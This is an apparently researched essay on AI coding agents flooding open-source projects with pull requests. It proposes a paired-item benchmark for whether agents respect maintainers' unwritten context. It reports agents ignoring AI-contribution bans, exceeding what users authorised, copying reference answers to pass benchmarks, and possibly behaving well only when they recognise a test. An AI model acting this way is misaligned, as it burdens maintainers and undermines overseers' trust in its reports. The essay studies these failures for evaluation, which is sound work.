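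Even so, disclosure appears to be rare. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* covers eight mainstream scientific Python projects that all ask contributors to disclose AI use. In the median project, only 4.56 percent of pull requests from 2026 included a disclosure. Compliance would be very poor if most contributors had used AI, but the study could not establish how many had. In 11 quantum computing projects, only three of which ask for disclosure, the median was 0.43 percent. Asking may therefore help, though contributors to the two groups of projects may also differ in how much they use AI.

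Raskin and colleagues found that 13.9 percent of the pull requests maintainers had marked as slop disclosed AI use from the start, and another 1.6 percent did so only after a maintainer asked. These figures don't measure how often contributors follow disclosure rules, because those who follow the rules are probably underrepresented in the sample and not every project in it requires disclosure. The sample also included 141 violations of AI policy, but this count can't provide a violation rate because nobody counted the contributors who read a policy and stayed away.

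An agent that doesn't disclose its involvement may be following a project's instructions. The Python project Requests, for instance, tells contributors to remove tags that name an AI tool as co-author. Zarzycki found that 7.4 percent of agent instruction files with rules about commit messages prohibit crediting an AI, and 3.5 percent require it.

Disclosure is also a much easier rule to follow than LLVM's ban, because it only requires adding a line to a pull request, while the ban requires giving the pull request up. Contributors who don't disclose AI use seem unlikely to give up a finished patch, although some may hide it for fear of rejection and would respect a clear reservation.

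People ignored contribution guidelines before agents existed. A 2019 study that Hora and colleagues cite compared projects' guidelines with what their developers did and found that most projects departed from their own prescribed process. An agent that obeyed every written rule might therefore follow the guidelines more strictly than the project's own members do.

Some maintainers now address agents directly. In their contribution guide, the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tell fully autonomous agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets. Yang and colleagues point out that such rules depend on agents reading and following them. In the AGENTS.md experiments, agents usually followed simple, specific instructions they had been given. The greater risk is probably that an agent searches GitHub for easy issues, picks one and starts coding without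 opening the guide.

When a contribution doesn't comply, LLVM's maintainers can paste a standard reply that asks the contributor to justify its value. If the contributor doesn't improve the patch enough, moderators can lock the conversation, but by then the patch has taken up somebody's time.

Software can enforce some rules earlier. Raskin and colleagues describe a bot in Nettacker, a security testing tool, that closed a pull request because its author had worked on an issue assigned to someone else. The table library's maintainers could assign the header-row bug to the workshop's organiser and have a similar bot close other people's patches for it. The agent would not need to understand the reservation, but somebody would still have to record it.

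### Limits that don't depend on the agent

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a setting that caps how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a repository at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests opened by a person's agent count towards that person's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Since August, maintainers have also been able to set one cap for a whole organisation (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

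Apache DataFusion, the database query engine, adopted a cap of three. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in less than three hours. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

A cap of three would have left at most three of those 12 pull requests in the queue, unless the author had marked the others as drafts. It doesn't stop a hundred new accounts from opening one pull request each, and GitHub acknowledges that it doesn't stop someone from sending patches to hundreds of repositories. At the start of December, DataFusion's total was still climbing, though it might have climbed faster without the cap. Another of the project's changes had a clearer effect. Automated tests had taken more than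 seven hours to start on some days, and the maintainers cut the wait to minutes by running the tests on contributors' own GitHub allowances.

A cap on open pull requests would not have protected the Matplotlib issue, because a single pull request was enough to take it. A cap might even make easy issues more attractive to agents, since a small patch is likely to merge quickly and make room for another, but nobody has tested this. A cap of three does beginners little harm at first, because few have four patches ready. It matters more when reviews are slow, and Yang and colleagues note that the extra waiting especially affects newcomers.

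Filtering by account history is harder on new contributors. Transformers, a library for working with AI models, has a bot that flags pull requests for reasons such as the account being new to GitHub or having copied an unusual number of repositories within 24 hours. Some projects use Vouch, a system in which new contributors may need an endorsement before they can take part. GitHub also plans to let people exceed a cap automatically if they have an older account, a previously merged pull request or membership of the organisation.

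These signals measure a person's standing, which an agent's operator may have and a beginner usually doesn't. A student who created an account for the October workshop could fail a check that an operator with a ten-year-old account would pass. A beginner wrongly accused in one project could also be unwelcome in others. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, publish a list of people they have blocked for bad AI contributions and invite other projects to use it.

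Some maintainers refuse all outside patches. In February, GitHub (2026) added settings that restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off. Turning them off also hides existing pull requests. In the table library, that would hide the three rejected patches to export_csv(), which were the best evidence that the maintainers had put off the change on purpose. Since June, maintainers have also been able to stop outsiders from opening issues (GitHub, 2026), which removes one way of asking whether anybody wants a fix.

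*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes projects that rely on their own agents. Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside pull requests. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests in late June. Vercel then set up agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes. Four weeks later, these agents were writing 25 to 35 percent of the project's merged pull requests and closing 70 to 80 percent of issues.

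Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, argues that maintainers can come to trust an agent they configured themselves and have watched fix a certain kind of bug many times. They have no such record for a stranger's agent. They can also tell their own agent about a workshop without announcing it publicly.

But an agent inside the project can still lack context. Unless somebody told it, it would not know that the table library's maintainers had rejected fast_total() on a call. A system built to clear the backlog might well write that function. Vercel's figures show how many issues its agents closed, but not whether any of them should have stayed open.

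This approach is hardest on beginners. If maintainers refuse outside pull requests and give the easy issues to their own agents, newcomers can no longer learn by taking a small fix through review. Flue treats the pull requests it closes somewhat like sales leads, and its creator, Fred Schott, says the project is still looking for the right way to bring in the people who sent them. That may suit people who already have something to offer, but it is less clear how a student would get to that point.

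### Who should carry the burden?

Maintainers mostly place responsibility on the person who submits the work. In the survey by Hora and colleagues, 43 percent of policies held the contributor accountable, and none stated the opposite. There is a good case for this, because the operator chooses the project, can read its guide in a few minutes and can decide not to send the patch.

The case is weaker when the operator never looks at individual projects. Lamb believes that most people behind the flood at DataFusion mean well, but that a prompt like "find and fix bugs in open source projects" does serious harm without looking malicious. MJ Rathbun's operator had given almost the same instruction. Robles and German conclude that nobody can be held accountable for a submission that no person directed, so projects should either require a human operator to accept responsibility or refuse fully autonomous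 contributions. Matplotlib's maintainers could hold Rathbun's operator responsible in principle, but the operator was anonymous and came forward only after the damage was done.

Operators can reply that they can't respect a norm nobody has written down. Only the maintainers know about the October workshop, and LLVM's example suggests that a useful rule can take very little effort to write. But maintainers didn't create the extra work, and each project would have to write and update its own rules. Hora and colleagues warn that a contributor who follows one project's rules may break another's. That is a real difficulty for an operator whose agent works in fifty projects, but the operator chose to work in that many at once.

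The companies that build the tools could reach far more people than any single project can. Yang and colleagues make this argument about platforms such as GitHub, saying that if platforms make work effortless to generate, they should also give maintainers better control over what comes in. The maintainers of the programming language Zig moved their project from GitHub to Codeberg, another host. They expected fewer violations of their AI ban there because GitHub had promoted its own AI tools heavily.

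A similar argument applies to developers who train coding agents. If agents read the contribution guide and the issue's thread by default before choosing a task, even those with careless operators would break fewer written rules. Training couldn't tell an agent about an unannounced workshop, so maintainers would still have to write that down. But training could teach the agent to raise its doubts with its operator, and to hold back if the operator replies "you respond, dont ask me", as MJ Rathbun's operator usually did.

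## How could sensitivity to context be tested?

Developers who trained an agent to raise such doubts would have trouble checking whether the training had worked. No published benchmark appears to test whether agents choose suitable issues, leave alone issues that belong to someone else, or consider how much a fix matters before starting it. A few benchmarks come close, and together they contain most of the parts such a test would need.

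### The closest existing tests

The closest existing test is RepoComplianceBench, from *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026). Yang, He and Zhou gave four agents 106 issues from 49 repositories with written rules about AI. Some rules ban AI contributions, some reserve a step for a person, such as opening the pull request, and others require disclosure or certain checks. The agents had to find the rules themselves.

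Leaving aside files that load automatically, the agents opened the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5 percent). Without help, no agent turned down work because the project banned AI, and none left a reserved step to a person. The researchers then copied the ban word for word into the instruction file that agents load at the start. Only GPT-5.5 responded, in three of 30 runs. When the researchers told agents afterwards which clause they had broken and asked them to put it right, the agents withdrew 13 of 117 contributions, and GPT-5.5 withdrew none of its 30. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it says that agents never refused under any condition.

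These results may still overstate the problem, because the agents only committed their changes and wrote a pull-request description inside a sandbox, which Yang and colleagues counted as submitting them. A patch on someone's own computer takes up none of a maintainer's time, and its owner can still decide not to send it. The samples are also small, and zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6 percent. All four models now have successors. The benchmark's rules apply to a whole project, so it can't show whether an agent notices context specific to one issue, such as a promise to keep it for a student.

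Other benchmarks involve the issue tracker but don't test judgement about it. In *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026), agents change priorities and assignees as instructed, for instance by lowering every unassigned medium-priority issue in a backlog to low. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026) puts the agent in the maintainers' position and tests its decisions about a queue of pull requests that affect one another. Somebody always wanted the change in SWE-bench and in RepoNormBench, where He and colleagues check how an agent makes it.

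*Confident and Wrong* (2026) tests whether agents can leave code alone when no change is needed. Like FixedBench, it gives agents reports of bugs that are already fixed, so the reason to stop is technical rather than social. Four models edited the working code in 60 to 90 percent of runs, though the 50 runs per model came from only ten tasks.

TiGanEval tests whether agents look for information missing from their instructions. Each task has a full and a partial instruction for the same project, and the agent can find everything missing from the partial one in the project itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The project's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The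 success rates of eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction. In many failed runs, the agent either never opened the relevant record or saw the evidence and didn't use it. However, the user wants the work done in every task, so leaving it alone is never the right answer.

### What one item would contain

The test proposed below, which nobody has built, draws on these benchmarks and on the evidence about labels, triage and rejected patches.

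A test item starts with a copy of a repository and its tracker, frozen at one date. The copy has to include the comments, labels, assignees and closed pull requests as they stood on that day. The date matters because some of the good first issues that Hoshikawa and colleagues studied went more than two months without that label, so a copy frozen in an issue's first week could lack the fact that the item is about.

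The agent then receives one issue from that tracker and a set of permitted actions. It can open a pull request, ask the maintainers a question, leave a comment such as a hint for whoever takes the issue, leave the issue alone, or choose another. It may edit its own copy of the code freely, because only opening a pull request uses up a maintainer's time. Every frozen tracker should contain at least one other issue that the maintainers clearly want fixed, so that an agent can hold back on the first and still do something useful.

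The agent has to finish by stating its choice, because otherwise an agent that got stuck would look considerate. In RepoComplianceBench, GPT-5.3-Codex made no contribution in 19 of its runs on projects that ban AI, and in all 19 it had failed to finish the task or given up on it.

The last part is a reference answer, the action or actions that the project's maintainers would have wanted on the freeze date. For example, if companies' import scripts rely on a doubled header row, the maintainers might be equally happy with silence or with a comment proposing a way to warn users first.

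An item should also record whether the agent's patch works, separately from whether it judged the context correctly. An agent may correctly see that the maintainers want a fix and then write a bad one. Other benchmarks already measure that failure, and using small bugs keeps it rare.

### Where the reference answers come from

Labels are the easiest evidence to collect. A "good first issue" label is only weak evidence that an agent should hold back, since experienced developers take many of these issues too. A newer problem with priority labels is that agents apply some of them. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the instructions that projects write for agents running on GitHub. One project, Thaw, instructs its agent to assess each bug's severity and impact and apply exactly one priority label. A test that treated such labels as correct would partly measure whether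 one agent agrees with another.

Assignments are less reliable than they look, because a person's name can stay on an issue long after they have lost interest. Some assignments also move back and forth between the same people, which usually means that they disagree about whose job it is. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) reports an overall median of about 0.5 percent for this back-and-forth, but 5 to 10 percent in roughly half of the trackers and around 25 percent in Second Life's. Agents make some assignments, and Matplotlib doesn't use assignments at all.

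Later closures show what the maintainers eventually did, which can differ from what they wanted on the freeze date, as it did with Matplotlib's speed-up. Closures also don't cover patches that nobody wrote. *BulkPR-Bench* has the same limit with queues of pull requests, because old records show which combinations maintainers tried but not how the others would have turned out. The recorded reasons are also sometimes wrong, as Aranda and Venolia found at Microsoft.

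The remaining option is to ask the maintainers, who know the reasons that were never recorded in the tracker and can say whether a patch would have been welcome even if nobody submitted one. But they also know how things turned out, and may remember being more certain than they were. The sensible approach is to use labels, assignments and closures to find promising issues, and to take the reference answer from maintainers who have reread the frozen tracker.

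### One fact changes, the code doesn't

A single test item can't show why an agent held back. The agent might have read the comment about the workshop, or it might hold back from everything. Matched pairs of items can distinguish these explanations. Both items in a pair have the same code, bug and tracker, except for one social fact that determines whether the maintainers want a patch.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of this kind to study agents that do more than their users asked, for example by deleting a backup of passwords while tidying a folder. The two versions of each task are byte-for-byte identical except for a block of text stating what the user has agreed to.

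For the header-row bug in the imaginary table library, the pairs could differ in one comment by a maintainer:

| Case | Patch wanted | Patch not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved issue | "The October workshop has enough exercises, so this one is free." | "We've picked this one for the October workshop, so please leave it." |
| Deferred trade-off | "We asked the companies that import these files, and nobody relies on the second header." | "Several companies' import scripts rely on the second header, so this waits for the next major version." |
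| Low priority | "We're keeping this module, and I can review a fix this week." | "We're replacing this module in spring, and nobody has time to review fixes to it." |

Both comments in each row mention the same subject and are of similar length. If only one of them mentioned a workshop, an agent could score well by stopping whenever it saw the word.

The comment is invented in at least one half of each pair, so it may contradict something else in the project. For example, a maintainer can't plausibly write that nobody relies on the second header if another issue contains three complaints from people who do. To address a similar problem, TiGanEval used one agent to build each task and another to look for contradictions and leaked answers, and people then ran agents on the task and repaired it. The real fact should also invite a patch in some pairs and rule one out in others, or agents could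 learn to distrust whichever half reads as edited.

### Moving the fact further away

Each pair can then appear in several versions that differ in where the fact sits.

In the easiest version, the context is given in a comment on the issue. In the next, it appears elsewhere in the project, such as in the contributing guide or a separate issue where the maintainers are planning the workshop. A harder version leaves it unstated but possible to infer. For the deferred trade-off, one half could show that the maintainers closed three earlier patches after somebody mentioned import scripts, and the other half that they closed the same patches because the tests failed. Since such evidence is only suggestive, asking a question should count as a right answer in the half where the maintainers don't want a patch.

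In the last version, the fact appears nowhere in the project, and the agent can get it only from a simulated maintainer. The two halves look identical until the agent asks, so the right response in both is to ask and then do what the maintainer says. Trinh and colleagues show how to make the simulated maintainer consistent. They simulate a colleague with a fixed model that compares each question with a list of registered gaps and gives the stored answer only if the question is about one of them.

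Comparing the versions would help show why an agent fails. An agent that respects a comment on the issue but misses the same words in the contributing guide has trouble finding relevant information. If it writes a patch even when the comment is on the issue itself, it is failing to act on information it already has. Judging by RepoComplianceBench, this second problem may well be common.

It is unknown how often real facts sit in each place. The nearest estimate comes from Liu and colleagues, who read 100 recorded sessions between users and agents. In 56 percent of the sessions, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52 percent could have been inferred from the project. Reasons for leaving an issue open may be harder to infer than technical requirements. Each version therefore needs its own score, because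 an average would depend on an arbitrary mix of versions.

Before an item goes into the test, somebody should check that the right answer depends on the contextual fact. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models failed it at least 95 percent of the time without the key information and at least one model solved close to 90 percent of such tasks with it. The equivalent here is to remove the fact and confirm that nobody can tell the item's two halves apart, then state the fact plainly and confirm that the right answer becomes obvious. People should do the second check, because agents sometimes proceed even after reading an explicit ban.

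### When is a patch worth the risk?

The reference answers say what the maintainers wanted, but an agent has to choose before it knows. Suppose it thinks there is a chance *p* that they want a patch. If they do, the patch saves them *b* minutes. If they don't, reviewing it wastes *c* minutes. On average the patch gains *p* × *b* and loses (1 − *p*) × *c*, and leaving the issue alone gains and loses nothing. Patching is better when

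*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose a wanted patch saves 60 minutes and an unwanted one wastes 30 minutes of review. An agent that can only patch or leave the issue alone should patch whenever it thinks the probability that the patch is wanted is above 30 / (60 + 30), or one third.

That is quite permissive, partly because it counts only review time. Review time is worth counting. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined documents about agents' pull requests and found that the most common complaint, made in 35 documents from 24 sources, was that reviewers can't keep up. Rejected work also seems to attract as much discussion as accepted work. Maintainers rejected 46 percent of the agents' fixes that Abujadallah and colleagues studied, and those fixes received almost half of the comments.

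But all nine documents by maintainers in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* complained about contribution norms, and minutes of review don't measure those complaints well. When an agent solves an issue reserved for a beginner, the exercise is lost too. If a maintainer had spent an hour and a half writing the issue up for a beginner, *c* would be 120 minutes and the threshold would rise to two thirds. For a deferred trade-off, the worst outcome is that a tired reviewer merges the patch and other people's scripts break. Each project's maintainers should therefore set *c* for each kind of issue before anyone sees how the agents behave.

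Suppose the agent can also ask the maintainer, who needs two minutes to read the question and answer it, and the agent then follows the answer. If the agent thinks a patch is as likely to be wanted as unwanted, patching straight away gains 15 minutes on average (half of 60 minus half of 30), leaving the issue alone gains nothing, and asking gains 28 (half of 60, minus 2). With these numbers, asking is the best choice whenever the agent puts the chance that the patch is wanted between about 3 and 93 percent. When the fact is nowhere in the project, the two halves of the pair make a wanted and an unwanted patch equally likely, so "ask" is the right answer.

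In an ordinary project, the odds may be far from even. If nearly every small confirmed bug is free for anyone to fix, an agent with no reason for doubt should send the patch without asking. The calculation also assumes a prompt reply. If an interruption takes up 20 minutes of the maintainer's time, because she loses her place in other work or has had forty such questions that week, asking is never better than both alternatives.

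### Scoring an agent

The basic results are two error rates: how often the agent opens a pull request that the maintainers don't want, and how often it fails to open one that they do. A single figure would hide the trade-off between them. Gloaguen and colleagues, for example, found that instructions that reduced needless edits also left more broken code unrepaired.

The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both halves right. The table covers 100 pairs in which the fact is written down somewhere, or 200 issues, half of them wanted. It uses the figures above of 60 minutes saved, 30 minutes wasted and 2 minutes for a question. The careful reader in the fourth row is invented, and its mistakes in the two halves are assumed to be unrelated.

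| Agent | Unwanted patches (of 100) | Missed patches (of 100) | Pairs right (of 100) | Minutes saved, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always patches | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Never patches | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 25 | 1,500 |
| Reads most of the record | 20 | 10 | 72 | 4,800 |
| Always asks, then obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,600 |
| Always right without asking | 0 | 0 | 100 | 6,000 |

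An agent that always patches would score 50 percent on ordinary accuracy, and so would one that never patches. Both would score zero if they had to get both issues in a pair right to earn credit, because neither changes its behaviour in response to the fact that differs between the two issues.

The coin-tosser gets both halves of 25 pairs right by luck. Subtracting the pairs in which an agent gets both halves wrong corrects for this, because the coin-tosser also has 25 of those. Any agent that ignores the fact then scores zero on average, however often it patches, while the careful reader's score drops only from 72 to 70.

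An agent that always asks the maintainers makes no mistakes and appears to save plenty of time, but it scores zero when the answer is already written down in the project. Without that rule, the best strategy would be to ask about every issue. When the project doesn't contain the answer, the agent has to ask, and it gets credit for a pair only if it asks in both halves and follows each reply. Trinh and colleagues' benchmark also penalizes unnecessary questions. An agent that needs 50 questions to settle four out of five gaps scores only 14.5 out of 100, because most of its questions were useless.

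The minutes saved measure how useful the agent would be on a particular mix of issues, which is a separate question. Always patching saves 3,000 minutes here because half of the patches are wanted, which is above the one-third threshold. If the maintainers wanted only 50 of the 200, the same agent would waste 1,500 minutes. Half of the patches in the pairs are wanted by design, so the results don't predict how many minutes the agent would save or waste on a real tracker. Predicting that would require a random sample of a project's open issues, with the maintainers' answers for each.

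Anyone reporting results should also name the agent software the model ran in. Qu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several agent products, and its rate of unauthorised actions ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent. The rates were lowest in the product that stops to ask before continuing.

### Leaks, memory and suspicion

Agents will look up the answer if they can. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revision of a popular benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. A test of context could leak even more, because the live issue tracker shows today's labels, later comments and the pull request that eventually closed the issue. The sandbox should connect only to the model, as in Dan and colleagues' revised set-up, and the code should come from a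 repository rebuilt without later commits, as in RepoComplianceBench. The tracker should also be rebuilt without later changes, using its log of who changed what and when.

A model may still remember an issue from its training. Pairs reduce this problem, since an agent that relies on memory will do the same thing in both halves of a pair and get one wrong. Using issues from after the model's training also helps, though it means replacing them regularly.

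Agents that recognise the test are harder to deal with, because a model that has learned to identify tests of restraint could behave well only when tested. Qu and colleagues found a simple version of this problem. Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what the user had authorised, but it overstepped in 17.1 percent of cases when the researchers removed only that text. They conclude that agents given such a list check their actions against it and stop working out the limits for themselves.

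So the instructions shouldn't mention reservations or say that leaving an issue alone is acceptable. A plain instruction like "find bugs and fix them", which is close to what MJ Rathbun's operator wrote, is a better test. A second round with explicit permission to hold back would show how much of the problem an operator could fix by adding one sentence. It would also help to surround the pairs with many ordinary issues and to keep some items private, as Trinh and colleagues do with a third of theirs. Even with these measures, a capable model might still notice that it is being tested.

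The reference answers will contain mistakes too. People had already checked the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but Dan and colleagues still repaired or removed 480 of them. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and found that 34.4 percent violated a task requirement. Its remedy is to keep writing new tests in response to what agents submit. For social facts, the nearest equivalent is to send an agent's reasons back to a maintainer whenever the agent disagrees with the reference answer, because the agent may have found a closed issue that everyone had forgotten.

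### Whose answer is right?

At least two maintainers should judge each pair independently, because maintainers of the same project may want different things. One would welcome any fix to the old export module, while the other has to review it. When Qu and colleagues had 50 of their runs classified again, agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and judging whether an agent had overstepped a stated boundary, as they did, is probably easier. Discarding every disputed pair would leave only the obvious cases. It would be better to exclude disputed pairs from the main score and report how often agents ask about them, since disagreement among maintainers is itself a good reason to ask.

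Norms also differ between projects. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026), a study of three deep-learning communities, lists rules for claiming and reassigning issues among the things a project can specify for itself. A three-week-old assignment may still be binding in one project but have lapsed in another. These differences don't affect comparisons within a pair, since both halves come from the same project, but an agent could do well by learning the habits of a few well-known projects. Scoring each project separately, and including some that developers never see, would show whether an agent had done this.

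Testing agents on live trackers would be more realistic, but the people who reviewed the patches would become part of an experiment without their consent. MJ Rathbun's operator also called that project a social experiment, and Shambaugh had not volunteered for it. Frozen copies and simulated maintainers avoid this problem. To check results against real conditions, researchers could ask a project for permission, let an agent work on its current tracker without being able to submit anything, and pay the maintainers to judge what it would have sent.

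### Human newcomers

A score of, say, 60 pairs out of 100 would be hard to interpret without a comparison. Human newcomers to a project also miss unwritten norms, so testers should give them some of the same items.

The human participants need to be experienced programmers who are new to the project. A real beginner would be right to take the reserved issue, because the maintainers are saving it for beginners. Participants wouldn't have to write patches; they could read the tracker for about twenty minutes and say what they would do. Agents could do the same exercise. If an agent says it would leave an issue alone but patches it in a full run, its mistake doesn't come from a lack of understanding.

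A person who saw both halves of a pair would spot the difference at once, so each participant should see only one. Researchers could then compare how often people patch in each half, which gives the same score, corrected for lucky guesses, as subtracting the wrong pairs from the right ones.

Existing records are a poor substitute for a new study. The newcomers whose merge rates Hoshikawa and colleagues tracked had mostly taken issues meant for newcomers, and nobody knows which of them used AI. Robbes and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 15 to 20 percent of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents to some extent, and warned that studies of human developers now have to detect and exclude agents' work. Participants in a new study would have to work without AI, probably with somebody watching.

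### How much would it cost?

SWE-Bench Pro V2 gives a rough idea of how long careful human judgement takes. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours per task, deciding whether suspected faults in 200 tasks were real.

Suppose the new test has 150 pairs, 50 each for reserved issues, deferred trade-offs and low-priority faults. If two maintainers each spend two hours judging every pair, the work takes 600 hours. A third opinion on one pair in five adds 60 hours, bringing the total to 660. If each half of a pair takes two hours instead, the total doubles to 1,320. At an assumed $100 an hour, the judgements would cost between $66,000 and $132,000. Having three newcomers spend twenty minutes each on every one of the 300 halves would add 300 hours.

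Those figures are probably too low. The engineers in SWE-Bench Pro V2 started from faults that an AI audit had already found, whereas somebody would have to find these issues and write the missing half of each pair. Trinh and colleagues put every task through five or six rounds of human review. But the maintainers wouldn't need to judge each pair again for every place the fact might appear, so 150 pairs would give 600 versions with little extra work. That would mean 1,200 runs for each agent.

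With 50 pairs for each case in each version, a score would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish an agent that ignores context from one that usually notices it, but not to rank two good agents. Money would be better spent on more pairs than on running each pair several times, because in *Confident and Wrong*, a model that attempted the same task five times nearly always succeeded every time or failed every time.

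The main constraint may be maintainers' time rather than money. Only people who know a project can say what its maintainers wanted, and they often have forty pull requests waiting. At two hours a pair, judging ten pairs would take a maintainer 20 hours, which is enough time to review 40 small patches.
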